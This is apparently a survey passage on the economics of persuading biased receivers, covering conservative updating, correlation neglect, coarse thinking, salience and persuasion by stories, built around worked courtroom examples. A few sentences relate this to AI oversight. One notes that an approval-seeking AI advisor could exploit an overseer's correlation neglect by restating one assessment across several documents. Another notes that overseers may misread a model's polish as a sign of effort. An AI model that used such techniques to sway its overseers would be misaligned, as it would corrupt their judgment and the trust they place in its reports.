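De Clippel and Zhang offer the example in answer to the economist Joel Sobel, who in 2013 suggested looking for circumstances in which biases do no harm, since such biases could survive evolution. The buyer's distrust even raises her payoff, but only because the firm knows about it. If the firm mistook the buyer with χ = 0.25 for a Bayesian, it would set the bar at 0.2. After its message, she would expect a value of 0.525, so she wouldn't buy, and her payoff would stay at 0.60.

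### What a conservative receiver is guaranteed

A conservative receiver leans towards the prior instead of a fixed opinion of her own. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) prove that, as a result, persuasion never leaves her worse off on average than no information, which is one of the two guarantees a Bayesian has. Their examples include an online marketplace that sends fraud warnings to merchants, some of whom discount what an algorithm tells them.

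The result holds because her belief lies on the straight line between the prior and the correct posterior. If a message persuades her to switch from her default action to another, the default is at least as good at the prior, and the new action is at least as good at her belief. The difference between the two expected payoffs changes at a constant rate along the line, so the new action is also at least as good at the correct posterior, which is further on. She therefore never makes a switch that lowers her expected payoff under the correct posterior, though she may fail to make one that would raise it. An overinferring receiver lacks this protection because her belief can go past the correct posterior.

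The guarantee is relative to hearing nothing, so she may still get less than a Bayesian would. How well she does depends partly on whether the sender knows her bias. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an event has a prior probability of 10 percent, and the receiver can do nothing, take a mild action or take a drastic one. She takes the mild action if she thinks the event is at least 20 percent likely, and the drastic one if she thinks it is at least 50 percent likely. The sender gets 2 from the mild action and 10 from the drastic one. The receiver's payoff from the mild action is 4 if the event occurs and −1 if it doesn't.

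A sender who believes the receiver is Bayesian gives her evidence that makes the correct probability either 0 or 0.5. If χ is 0.8, the evidence that should raise her belief to 0.5 raises it only to 0.18, so she does nothing and gets 0. A sender who knew her bias would strengthen that evidence until the correct probability was 0.6. She would then take the mild action one time in six, for an average payoff of 1/3.

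If χ is two thirds, the evidence designed for a Bayesian takes her to 0.23. That is enough for the mild action, and she gets 0.3 on average. A sender who knew her bias would see that a correct probability of 0.4 is enough. He would weaken the evidence, and her payoff would fall to 0.25. A Bayesian receiver would get 0.3 in this example, so conservatism can leave her either better or worse off than a Bayesian even when the sender's aims differ from her own. (Pan and colleagues also study how a sender can discover χ from her choices.)

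The guarantee and the narrow range of beliefs hold only for a receiver who gets a single message. If the sender can repeat the message, each repetition moves her beliefs further.

### Misjudging how far interests coincide

Senkov and Kerman give an example of a receiver who ignores the connection between two features of the world. A company will continue a project only if it expects a profit, while a consultant cares only whether the project is sustainable. Each gets a payoff of 1 when the decision is right by its own standard and 0 otherwise. Of all possible projects, 15 percent are sustainable and profitable, 20 percent are sustainable but lose money, 15 percent are profitable but unsustainable, and 50 percent are neither.

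If the company knows these figures, the consultant recommends every sustainable project and a third of the profitable but unsustainable ones, which is just enough to give a recommended project an even chance of being profitable. Her expected payoff is 0.95. The company's is 0.7, the same as it would get by terminating every project.

A company that ignores the link between sustainability and profitability thinks that only 30 percent of sustainable projects make money, when the true figure is 43 percent. It therefore needs more persuading, and the consultant has to recommend 72 percent of the profitable but unsustainable projects. Her payoff falls to 0.892, and the company's rises to 0.758.

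The same mistake hurts the company when the features tend to exclude each other. Suppose each feature is as common as before, but only 5 percent of projects have both. Then 30 percent are sustainable but lose money, 25 percent are profitable but unsustainable, and 40 percent are neither. A company that ignores the link still thinks that 30 percent of sustainable projects are profitable, although only 14 percent are. By Senkov and Kerman's formulas, this mistake raises the consultant's payoff from 0.75 to 0.83 and lowers the company's from 0.70 to 0.62, which is less than the company would get by terminating every project.

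Senkov and Kerman prove that ignoring the link helps the receiver if and only if it makes him underestimate how often he and the sender want the same thing. In their model, when the two disagree, exactly one of them gets the decision it wants, so one party's gain is always the other's loss. By this reasoning, an overseer who overestimates how far an advisor's aims are from her own would get better advice from it, provided the advisor takes her opinion into account.

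### The price with an honest advisor

All these benefits arise because the bias makes a self-interested sender reveal more. An advisor who shares the receiver's goals already tells her whatever would help. Azrieli and Das point out that a Bayesian then does at least as well as a receiver with any bias, because after every message she picks the best action given the evidence.

In Azrieli and Das's example, the receiver can bet on either of two equally likely states or abstain. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one loses 2 and abstaining pays 0, so she bets only if she is at least two thirds sure. The advisor has the same payoffs and fully reveals the state. A receiver with χ of two thirds or less always bets correctly and gets 1. If χ is higher, she is still less than two thirds sure after the advisor reveals the state, so she abstains and gets 0, as she would without advice.

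Milder conservatism also harms the receiver when an honest advisor's evidence is good but not conclusive. If an honest investigator reports that a defendant is 60 percent likely to be guilty, the judge with χ = 0.5 believes the probability is only 42.5 percent and acquits. She is right in 40 percent of such cases, while a Bayesian judge, who convicts, is right in 60 percent.

More detail can also make her decisions worse. Suppose a report makes guilt 75 percent likely, just enough for this judge to convict. A fuller report divides the same defendants into two equal groups, with guilt 65 percent likely in one and 85 percent likely in the other. She now acquits the first group, so her accuracy over both falls from 75 to 60 percent. Azrieli and Das cite a general result by Whitmeyer (2024) that any distortion function other than Bayes' rule makes more information harmful in some decision problem.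 By Pan and colleagues' guarantee, a conservative receiver still does no worse than she would with no information.

Azrieli and Das note that revealing everything is not always an honest advisor's best single message, even when the advisor and the receiver want the same thing. By contrast, *Inform and persuade* (2026) concludes that full disclosure is still the best policy for a benevolent expert advising someone who overlooks parts of the problem or updates irrationally, although better information can harm such a person.

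### Inattention as a shield

A receiver can also resist persuasion by not paying attention. *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025) studies a receiver who gets information only if she makes an effort to attend to it. In the running example, the investigation that is best for the prosecutor leaves a Bayesian judge no more accurate than she would be without it, so she wouldn't read the report if doing so took any effort.

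The prosecutor can respond by making the report worth reading. If the effort of reading is as bad for the judge as a loss of 0.05 in accuracy, he has to raise her accuracy from 0.75 to 0.80, which he does by incriminating fewer innocent people. His conviction rate falls from 50 to 45 percent. The judge's effort cancels out her gain in accuracy, so she is no better off, and the prosecutor is worse off. The innocent defendants she no longer convicts are the ones who gain.

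A rationally inattentive receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly but chooses how much information to take in, given the cost of attention. De Clippel and Zhang mention two models of how a sender can best persuade her. In Bloedel and Segal's (2018) model, the cost grows with how much her perceptions reveal about the sender's messages. Her belief after a message then depends on her own payoffs and on the whole signal, so she has no distortion function. In Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei's model, the cost takes a form that gives her one, so the sender can account for her inattention by concavification, as he would for any other bias that has a distortion function.

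How well inattention protects the receiver depends on what makes her stop paying attention. If she ignores an investigation only when it has too many possible results, a sender can persuade her as easily as a Bayesian, as long as she can handle as many results as there are states. The judge faces two states, guilty and innocent, so she needs to handle only two results.

De Clippel and Zhang describe another receiver, who learns nothing from a test unless every possible result would settle the question for certain. A prosecutor facing such a judge does best to reveal everything, so the judge's verdicts are all correct. But the judge also learns nothing from an honest investigator whose tests sometimes leave room for doubt.

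## Models of a receiver who gets many messages

A Bayesian judge reaches the same final belief whether she reads the evidence all at once or piece by piece. The prosecutor could therefore replace any series of reports with a single investigation that produces the same final beliefs with the same probabilities. A judge with a biased updating rule may reach a different verdict if the same evidence comes in more pieces or in another order.

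In Azrieli and Das's model, the sender chooses each new signal after seeing the results of the earlier ones, and he can stop at any time. The receiver applies her biased rule after every message and uses the resulting belief as her prior for the next one.

### The order of the messages

Suppose for the moment that the conservative judge with χ = 0.5 starts with even odds. She gets the results of two tests, each right 75 percent of the time. One incriminates the defendant and the other clears him, so the results cancel out and the correct probability of guilt is 0.5 in either order.

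If the incriminating result comes first, the conservative judge's belief rises to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. A Bayesian starting from 0.625 would fall to 0.357 after reading the clearing result. The conservative judge moves only half that distance, to 0.491. If the clearing result comes first, she ends at 0.509. If she convicts at 0.5 or above, she would therefore acquit in the first case and convict in the second.

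Concavification worked for a biased receiver because the correct posterior determined her belief, and her belief determined her action. Here the same correct posterior can lead to two different beliefs and two different verdicts, so the prosecutor has no single payoff curve to concavify. Kobayashi handles the two-message case by concavifying twice. The first concavification gives the most the sender can get from the second message, given the beliefs both parties hold after the first message. The second is applied to those values. This requires a modified distortion function that is unwieldy even for a conservative receiver. Azrieli and Das point out that finding the best sequence of messages of any length is a hard dynamic programming problem even in very simple settings, so they ask only whether some sequence beats the best single message.

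### Reopening a closed case

In the running example, with a prior of 0.25, the best single investigation leads the judge with χ = 0.5 to convict a third of all defendants. The other two thirds, all innocent, receive a clear report. A Bayesian would then put the probability of guilt at 0, and no later evidence could change that. The conservative judge puts it at 0.125, so later evidence could still raise it.

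He can run a second test that incriminates every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in 49. Starting from her belief of 0.125, Bayes' rule gives

0.125 / (0.125 + 0.875/49) = 0.875.

Her belief moves halfway from 0.125 to 0.875, to 0.5, and she convicts. Only innocent people take this second test, so it raises the conviction rate by 2/3 × 1/49, or 1.4 percentage points, from 33.3 to 34.7 percent. Further tests of the same kind raise it to 35.1 percent.

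A long series of very weak findings works better. The prosecutor keeps releasing them and stops when the judge's belief reaches 0.5. In the limit of many tiny steps, she convicts every guilty defendant and the following share of the innocent:

((1/0.75)³ − 1) / ((1/0.5)³ − 1) = 0.196.

That comes to 39.7 percent of all defendants. The exponent is (1 + χ)/(1 − χ), which is 1 for a Bayesian judge, and the formula then gives the familiar one third of the innocent. The prosecutor gains because the judge's belief in guilt falls too little after each finding in the defendant's favour, and because he can stop as soon as she is ready to convict.

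Azrieli and Das also show that a sequence can achieve only so much. When a defendant is innocent, new evidence on average lowers a Bayesian's belief in guilt, or at best leaves it where it was. A conservative judge moves in the same direction by a smaller amount, so her average belief about innocent defendants ends no higher than 0.25, however long the sequence. She convicts only at 0.5 or above. If she convicted more than half of the innocent, her average belief about them would have to exceed 0.25. She therefore convicts at most half of them, and at most

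0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625

of all defendants. This is an upper bound, and Azrieli and Das do not claim that any sequence reaches it.

No sequence of messages from this prosecutor, however long, can beat the Bayesian cap of 50 percent, because the same argument gives a lower ceiling when it is applied to odds. When the defendant is innocent, a Bayesian's odds of guilt do not rise on average. Odds are a convex function of belief, so the conservative judge's new odds are at most the weighted average of her old odds and the Bayesian's new ones, with weights χ and 1 − χ. Her average odds for innocent defendants therefore stay at or below the prior odds of 1/3. She convicts only when her odds are at least 1, so she convicts at most a third of innocent defendants and half of all defendants. The prosecutor's best sequence convicts between 39.7 and 50 percent of defendants.

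She also loses her other protection, that a message never leaves her worse off than silence, when a hostile sender can send many messages. Suppose χ is 0.7 and the sender wants wrong verdicts. He first reveals the truth. If the defendant is guilty, the judge's belief in guilt rises only to 0.475, so she acquits, and he stops. If the defendant is innocent, her belief falls to 0.175, and he keeps sending weak findings that occasionally raise it to 0.5, where she convicts. She acquits all of the guilty and convicts some of the innocent, so her accuracy is below the 0.75 she would get by ignoring him.

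### Where repetition pays

The courtroom is one of many settings in which a sequence beats a single message. Azrieli and Das prove a general result for receivers with two actions and a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state. They assume that the receiver never rules out a state completely, and that if she keeps getting evidence that points to the same correct posterior, her belief approaches it. The sender then gains from sequences in every such problem if and only if some weighted average of the receiver's possible beliefs after a message always equals the prior. Conservative updating meets this condition. If an updating rule fails it, then in some problem the sender can move every possible belief past the receiver's threshold with one message. He then always gets the action he wants, so a second message cannot help him.

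In another of their settings, the sender's payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's belief, as it might for a company that wants an analyst's estimate as high as possible. The prior is 0.5 and χ is 0.5. A single message is useless, because a conservative receiver's beliefs average to the prior whatever he sends, and he gets 0.5. With a sequence, he reveals the truth and stops if it is bad, which leaves her at 0.25. If it is good he repeats the proof until she is nearly certain. His average payoff approaches 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625. (That this equals the first ceiling in the courtroom is a coincidence.)

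The sender can do a little better by first sending a favourable report in every good case and in about 41.5 percent of the bad ones. The receiver then starts the next round with a higher belief in those bad cases, so revealing the truth lowers that belief only to 0.30, and the sender's payoff approaches 0.635. The corresponding upper bound is 0.75, and nobody has found the sender's best strategy.

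Repetition helps an honest advisor too, because a second proof can persuade the conservative bettor who abstained after the first. If χ is 0.8, one proof raises her belief from 0.5 to 0.6, and a second raises it to 0.68, just past the two thirds she needs, so she bets correctly. Azrieli and Das show that, when sender and receiver want the same thing, a sequence helps exactly when the best single message gives them less than full information would. A rule against repetition would therefore hamper honest advisors as well as dishonest ones.

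These results depend on how the receiver carries her bias from one message to the next. If she processes all the messages correctly and distorts only her final conclusion, the sender gains nothing from sending them in sequence. If she leans back towards her original prior after every message, rather than towards her latest belief, repetition helps the sender much less. For the judge with χ = 0.5, her belief then stays at 0.625 however often she sees proof of guilt. Azrieli and Das leave a fuller analysis of that receiver for later work.

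### Rules that make timing irrelevant

Some biased receivers, like Bayesians, always reach the same belief whether they see two messages together or one after the other. Cripps (2018) calls their updating rules divisible. The judge with α = 1 and β = 2 has a divisible rule because she squares every likelihood ratio. A report that favours guilt by 2 to 1 counts as 4 to 1, and one that favours it by 1.5 to 1 counts as 2.25 to 1. Together they count as 9 to 1, the same as a single report that favours guilt by 3 to 1. The prosecutor gets convictions in 68 percent of cases with one report and cannot do better with a hundred, provided the judge allows for any overlap between them.

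Cripps showed that, under a technical condition, every divisible rule amounts to converting a belief to another scale, applying Bayes' rule there and converting the result back. The judge with β = 2, for example, in effect takes the square root of her odds, multiplies by the correct likelihood ratio and squares the answer.

Kobayashi studies a large class of updating rules, those under which proof of a state leads to the same belief whatever the receiver thought before. For these rules, Kobayashi proves that the sender is indifferent between one message and two in every persuasion problem if and only if the rule is divisible. Conservative updating falls outside this class because proof moves a conservative receiver only part of the way to certainty, so her new belief depends on her old one. Kobayashi gives a similar result for rules that, like hers, leave the receiver's belief unchanged after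 an uninformative message. This result uses a weaker form of divisibility and assumes that the sender's payoff does not depend on the state. Conservative updating fails the weaker condition too, so in some problem the sender strictly prefers a sequence of messages to a single one.

A judge who neglects base rates changes her belief even after an empty message, and changes it again after each further one. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the first empty message raises her odds of guilt from 1/3 to 0.58, the square root of 1/3, and the second raises them to 0.76. The prosecutor can therefore send a few empty messages first and put his evidence in the final message.

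| Empty messages before the report | Innocent defendants who can get the incriminating report | Share she convicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

With enough empty messages, the conviction rate approaches 1 for any prior below one half. Kobayashi regards such extreme outcomes as unnatural in some contexts and suggests that a modeller might limit the number of messages or choose another rule. A judge seems unlikely to forget the base rate again each time she receives an empty envelope, though she might well do so each time she receives a long, inconclusive document.

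Giving the prior too much weight has the opposite effect on a judge who leans towards innocence, because every message makes her lean further. The 2025 version of Kobayashi's paper concluded that a sender who has to use two messages is worse off with such a receiver. The later version finds that he is indifferent in the courtroom example. He puts all his evidence in the first message, which takes the judge to even odds, and giving even odds too much weight does not change them. He is worse off, however, if she convicts at a belief below one half. With α = 2, β = 1 and a threshold of 0.4, a compulsory second message lowers his conviction rate from 37.5 to 35.2 percent. A prosecutor who is free to stop after one message avoids this loss.

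### Several copies of one report

Unlike the receivers above, who distort each message, a receiver with correlation neglect goes wrong only when she combines several messages, because she treats related reports as independent. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, cite several experiments in which people made this mistake, and work out what a sender can do with such a receiver. Senkov and Kerman (2024), in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, note that this mistake differs from overlooking a link between features of the world.

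Suppose that she sees m reports, and that the first on its own would lead a Bayesian to the posterior μ₁, the second to μ₂ and so on. With prior p, her belief in a state ω is proportional to

μ₁(ω) × μ₂(ω) × … × μₘ(ω) / p(ω)^(m − 1).

Each posterior includes the prior, so multiplying m posteriors counts the prior m times. Dividing by the prior m − 1 times removes the extra copies. The formula is Bayes' rule for independent reports, and it is wrong only because the reports are not independent. The order in which she reads the reports does not affect the result.

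With two states it is simpler to multiply odds. Let the prosecutor give the judge four copies of one report, each of which she takes for a separate investigation. Every guilty defendant gets the incriminating version, and so does a share x of the innocent. One copy has a likelihood ratio of 1/x, so after four copies her odds of guilt are

(1/3) × (1/x)⁴.

She convicts if these are at least 1, so x can be as high as (1/3)^(1/4) = 0.76. The conviction rate is then 0.25 + 0.76 × 0.75 = 0.82.

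| Copies | Innocent defendants with incriminating reports | Correct probability of guilt when she convicts | Share she convicts | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The second row is identical to the result for the overinferring judge with β = 2. A judge who receives m copies and neglects their common origin overinfers with β = m, except that the prosecutor now chooses β. Ten copies of a report that moves the correct probability of guilt from 0.25 to 0.27 lead the judge to convict nine defendants in ten. Two-thirds of her verdicts are then wrong, compared with a quarter if she ignored the prosecutor.

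With a hundred copies, the prosecutor can also leave her 99 percent sure of guilt in 96 percent of cases. Levy and colleagues prove that this holds generally for a sender who wants the receiver to hold the same belief in every state. The sender picks a report that shifts the correct posterior very slightly toward that belief and repeats it. Bayes plausibility allows a slight shift in nearly every case, and repetition makes the shift in the receiver's belief large. Levy and colleagues had already shown in a 2018 working paper that identical copies are the best strategy in two-action problems like the courtroom. An AI advisor that seeks approval regardless of the merits is in the prosecutor's position, and it could produce the copies by restating one assessment in several documents.

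### Misleading the receiver in every state

A sender who wants the receiver to believe the opposite of the truth needs more than copies. In Levy and colleagues' example, the two states, 0 and 1, are equally likely. The receiver takes action H if she thinks the probability of state 1 is at least 2/3, action L if she thinks it is at most 1/3, and otherwise an action in between. The sender wants H in state 0 and L in state 1.

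With one report, the sender does best to make it right two thirds of the time, which is just accurate enough for the receiver to act on it. It misleads her in the other third of cases. With two copies, each report can be less accurate because she will count it twice. An accuracy of 0.586 gives odds of 1.41 to 1, and counting the report twice squares those odds to about 2 to 1, which raises her belief to 2/3. The sender now misleads her 41 percent of the time. Levy and colleagues call this amplification.

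The sender cannot exceed one half, however many copies he adds. A report favours state 1 only if it occurs more often in state 1 than in state 0. So if all the reports always agree, they indicate the true state more often than not.

To go further he has to make the reports disagree in a planned way. Suppose that he has three reports, each right two thirds of the time. When the true state is 1, half the time all three indicate 1. In the other half exactly one of them, chosen at random, indicates 1, and the other two indicate 0. Each report then indicates 1 with probability

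1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3,

exactly the accuracy it is supposed to have. When the receiver sees two reports for 0 and one for 1, she lets one pair cancel and is left with a single report for 0. Her belief in state 1 is 1/3, so she takes action L, which is wrong. State 0 works the same way in reverse. The sender misleads her half of the time.

Under this structure, a receiver who knew how the sender had combined the three reports would know that two reports for 0 and one for 1 can occur only when the state is 1, and would choose correctly every time. A receiver who neglects the correlation draws the opposite conclusion in half of all cases.

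The sender does better still with ten reports, each right 60 percent of the time. In state 1, all ten indicate 1 in a third of cases and exactly four do in the other two thirds, which gives an average accuracy of 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6. When six reports indicate 0 and four indicate 1, the receiver assigns state 1 a probability of 0.31, so the sender misleads her two thirds of the time. With a hundred reports, each right 53 percent of the time, he could mislead her 89 percent of the time by having 47 reports indicate the truth in those cases and all hundred in the rest.

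| Reports | Accuracy of each | How the sender combines them | How often he misleads her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.59 | Identical copies | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.67 | Planned disagreement | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.60 | Planned disagreement | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.53 | Planned disagreement | 0.89 |

Levy and colleagues prove this for any finite number of states. The sender can choose a target belief for each state, even one that contradicts the state. With enough reports, he can bring the receiver as close to that belief as he likes, with a probability as near to 1 as he likes. Under mild continuity conditions, his payoff approaches what he would get if he could dictate her beliefs.

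In the proof, the sender makes each report barely informative. With two states, a report is right with probability 1/2 + 1/√m. The receiver believes the reports are independent, so she expects close to half of them to favour each state and treats a small departure from the expected split as strong evidence. In each state, the sender nearly always produces the split that leads to the belief he wants, and this split approaches half and half as m grows. In the few remaining cases, all the reports favour the true state, which raises each report's accuracy to the level the receiver knows it to have. The sender needs fewer of these cases when individual reports are weaker.

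This is far more power than a sender has over the conservative judge, whom no sequence can take past the Bayesian cap. It is also more than he has over a receiver with a wrong prior. Levy and colleagues note that Alonso and Câmara's receiver, in a similar example, could not be fully manipulated.

### Receivers who suspect a common source

Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case. It assumes that the sender commits in advance to the joint behaviour of all the reports and can use as many as he needs. It also assumes that the receiver knows how accurate each report is on its own but perceives no correlation between them. A sender with few reports faces a trade-off, because each one has to be fairly accurate, and accurate reports are hard to make contradict each other. He can't, for example, give her proof of both state 0 and state 1. The theorem doesn't cover competing senders,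 but in *Polarized extremes and the confused centre* the same economists study competing campaigns aimed at voters who neglect correlation.

The need for many reports offers little protection in the courtroom, where eight copies already produce a conviction rate of 90 percent. The assumption that receivers neglect correlation entirely is more doubtful. Levy and colleagues leave partial neglect as an open question and suggest two earlier models of people who perceive some correlation, by Ellis and Piccione (2017) and by Levy and Razin (2020), as possible starting points. No later theorem seems to have settled how much of the result survives under partial neglect, but the running example suggests that it depends on the form the partial awareness takes.

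A judge who discounts repetition might count each copy after the first as a quarter of an independent report. Ten copies then count as 3.25 reports, and the conviction rate is 78 percent instead of 92. Sending more copies makes up for the discount, and with enough of them she convicts nearly everyone.

A judge who suspects that the copies have one source is better protected. Suppose she thinks the m reports are equally likely to be all copies of one report or all independent. If a share x of innocent defendants get the incriminating version, she thinks an innocent defendant would face m incriminating reports with probability 0.5x + 0.5x^m, and she convicts if this is at most 1/3. Adding copies shrinks only the second term. With ten copies she convicts 74 percent of defendants, and she never convicts more than 75 percent however many she receives. This ceiling falls as she thinks a common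 source more likely, and it disappears if she gives a common source a probability below one third.

The prosecutor can get round this suspicion by making the reports differ. Suppose he again has ten reports, and arranges that every guilty defendant gets nine incriminating reports and one clear one, with the clear one placed at random. He does the same for 78.5 percent of innocent defendants, and gives the rest ten clear reports. A dissenting report proves to the judge that the ten are not copies, so she now treats them as fully independent. On its own, each report incriminates 90 percent of the guilty and 70.65 percent of the innocent, so she computes a likelihood ratio of

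(0.9/0.7065)⁹ × (0.1/0.2935) = 3.01,

which is enough to convict. The conviction rate is 84 percent, higher than any number of identical copies could achieve with the same judge. To protect herself she would have to suspect not only that the reports are copies, but that whoever produced them also planned the disagreement.

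## Models of persuasion by category, salience and story

The senders described so far decide what the judge gets to read. By the time a lawyer makes a closing argument, the evidence is already in, and he can only tell the judge what it means. Economists have modelled several senders who likewise leave the evidence alone and change how the receiver interprets it. Some lead the receiver to give an uninformative fact the meaning it has in another context. Others draw attention to the most flattering of several true figures, or supply a story about how the evidence arose.

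### Meaning borrowed from another situation

Alberto Culver advertised its Natural Silk Shampoo with the slogan "We put silk in the bottle". The shampoo did contain some silk, but a company spokesman conceded that silk doesn't really do anything for hair. In *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion*, Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2008) attribute the slogan's appeal to coarse thinking, the habit of grouping different situations in one category and reacting to all of them alike. Buyers group shampoo with hair, and because silkiness is a good quality in hair, they think better of a shampoo that contains silk. The paper calls this transference.

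In the model, a receiver judges the quality of something after getting a message about it. Her estimate is

w × (correct estimate in her situation) + (1 − w) × (correct estimate in the other situation),

where w is her own situation's share of the category. A message that carries no information in her situation still moves her if it carries some in the other.

Suppose that every defendant matches on a worthless forensic test, and that the judge groups this test with fingerprinting, where a match makes guilt 95 percent likely. If the two tests are equally common, her belief after a match is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.60. She convicts everyone, and would acquit only if the worthless test made up more than 64 percent of the category. No distortion function can describe this judge, because a match on the worthless test and any other uninformative message both leave the correct probability of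 guilt at 0.25, but only the match changes her belief.

A sender who faces Bayesians never pays to produce a useless message, because they would ignore it. Mullainathan and colleagues show that a sender who faces coarse thinkers will pay for one as long as it costs less than the difference it makes in the other situation in the same category, multiplied by that situation's share of the category. Understanding the sender's strategy does not help the receiver. If she overvalues silk in a shampoo, for example, she will still overvalue it after learning why the seller added it. Mullainathan and colleagues cite an experiment by Carpenter, Glazer and Nakamoto (1994) in which people preferred down jackets with "alpine class fill" even after learning that the attribute was irrelevant.

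Coarse thinking can also make people react too little. If a piece of news is informative in the receiver's situation but not in the other situation, her beliefs move only a fraction w as far as they should.

A sender can also change the category the receiver uses, which Mullainathan and colleagues call framing. Many customers knew that the car rental company Avis was smaller than Hertz. Its slogan, "We are number two. We try harder", encouraged them to think of Avis as an underdog instead of a loser, so its smaller size counted in its favour. In the model, the receiver uses only the more probable category given what she has seen. The model has only one persuader, but a rival who got her to switch categories again would completely replace the first persuader's frame.

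An overseer who groups an AI system's reports with those of her colleagues could make the same mistake. Polish and detail are signs of effort in a colleague's report, but a language model produces them with almost no effort, whether or not its conclusions are sound.

### Making one figure stand out

A receiver may know and understand every relevant figure, yet give too much weight to whichever catches her attention. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer built a theory of choice on this idea, which they call salience. An option's attribute is salient when its level differs proportionally by a large amount from the average across the options. The receiver gives too little weight to less salient attributes.

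Suppose a doctor is choosing between two drugs. Out of every 100 patients, the standard drug cures 80 and causes side effects in 20, while the new one cures 90 and causes side effects in 32. She cares equally about a cure and a side effect, so the standard drug is slightly better, scoring 80 − 20 = 60 to the new drug's 90 − 32 = 58. The side effects stand out to her because 32 is proportionally much further from 20 than 90 is from 80. If she therefore gives cures half weight, the standard drug scores 0.5 × 80 − 20 = 20 and the new drug scores 0.5 × 90 − 32 = 13.

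An advisor who wants to sell the new drug can report failures instead of cures. The standard drug fails in 20 patients and the new one in 10. Failures now stand out to the doctor, who halves the weight she gives to side effects. The standard drug scores −20 − 0.5 × 20 = −30 and the new one scores −10 − 0.5 × 32 = −26, so she prescribes the new drug. Both presentations are accurate and contain the same information.

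How much the advisor can influence the doctor depends on how heavily the doctor discounts what she isn't attending to. With a discount of one half, she accepts up to two extra side effects for each failure avoided, so she goes back to the standard drug once the new one harms 40 patients in 100. A rival advisor could restate the failures as cures, and her choice would then depend on which version she had in mind when she wrote the prescription.

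### Stories that fit the known facts

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, working paper 2019; *American Economic Review* 2021) studies a persuader who explains data that the receiver already has. The receiver starts with a prior and a default model, which is an account of how the data arose. The persuader, who has seen the data, proposes another model. If it makes the data at least as probable as the default does, the receiver adopts it and updates by Bayes' rule as though it were true. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers can judge a model but can't invent one, and that they don't allow for the persuader having chosen the model after seeing the data.

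This rule for adopting a story limits how far the persuader can move her. Write p for the prior probability of a state and L for the probability that the story gives the data in that state. The story's fit, F, is the sum of p × L over all the states. Bayes' rule puts her belief in a state at

p × L / F.

Since L is a probability, it is at most 1, so her belief can't exceed p/F. She adopts the story only if F is at least as large as the fit of her default, F₀. Her belief in every state is therefore at most

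p / F₀.

The persuader can also reach any belief b that stays within this limit in every state. He proposes a story in which each state gives the data the probability b × F₀/p. None of these probabilities exceeds 1, the story fits exactly as well as the default, and Bayes' rule leads from it to b. (Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that she adopts the persuader's story when there is a tie.)

For the judge with a prior of 0.25, the limit on her belief in guilt is 0.25/F₀. If her default gives the evidence a probability of 0.5, the prosecutor can raise her belief to 0.5 and win a conviction. If that probability is 0.25, he can make her certain of guilt, and if it is 0.8, he can't get her past 0.31. So he needs evidence that she has trouble explaining. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, nobody can persuade a basketball fan that one successful free throw marks the next LeBron James. Players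 make free throws all the time, and a story in which only a future LeBron James makes them would make a common event very rare.

The true explanation may fit the data badly, particularly when chance plays a large part. In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor thinks beforehand that every success rate is equally likely, and by default she assumes, correctly, that one rate governs all five startups. Under that assumption, the record has a probability of 1.7 percent and the next startup has a 57 percent chance of success. A promoter suggests that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups matter for predicting the next one. Under his story, the record has a probability of 8.3 percent and the next startup has an 80 percent chance of success. The investor adopts the false story because the record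 is five times as likely under it as under the true one. If she is willing to consider any story he proposes, he can raise her forecast to 99 percent.

More data can make the judge easier to mislead. Suppose the case file also records an irrelevant detail that takes one of two values equally often. Under the judge's default model, the whole file is then half as probable as before, so the highest belief the prosecutor can induce doubles, up to a maximum of certainty. This works only if she is willing to believe that the detail matters. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that with enough data open to interpretation, a persuader can induce any belief that the unambiguous evidence doesn't rule out. Unambiguous evidence limits persuasion, and enough of it makes persuasion impossible.

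Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider two more cautious receivers. One demands a better fit from persuaders whose interests differ from hers. If the judge required the prosecutor's story to make the evidence twice as probable as her default does, the most he could achieve would fall by half. But they warn that such a rule may backfire, because it makes her less responsive to all data. The other receiver averages the stories she has heard instead of choosing one. The table shows the effect on the judge if she weights each story by its fit and her default treats the evidence as equally likely whether the defendant is guilty or innocent.

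| Probability the default gives the evidence | Highest belief in guilt if she picks one story | Highest belief in guilt if she averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.79 |

Averaging over stories makes the receiver harder to persuade when the evidence surprises her, but easier to persuade when her default story already explains it well, because she then gives some weight even to a story that fits worse.

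A persuader's story can help the receiver. A patient who can't interpret a test result learns something from a doctor's explanation even if it is slanted, but a receiver whose default interpretation is correct can only be misled.

### Rival stories and private audiences

Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when two persuaders want to move a receiver's belief in opposite directions, and she is open to any story, her belief ends up at her prior. A story that moves her far from the prior must fit the data badly, so the other persuader can win with a story that fits better. In the story that fits best, the data were bound to turn out as they did whatever the state, so she learns nothing from them.

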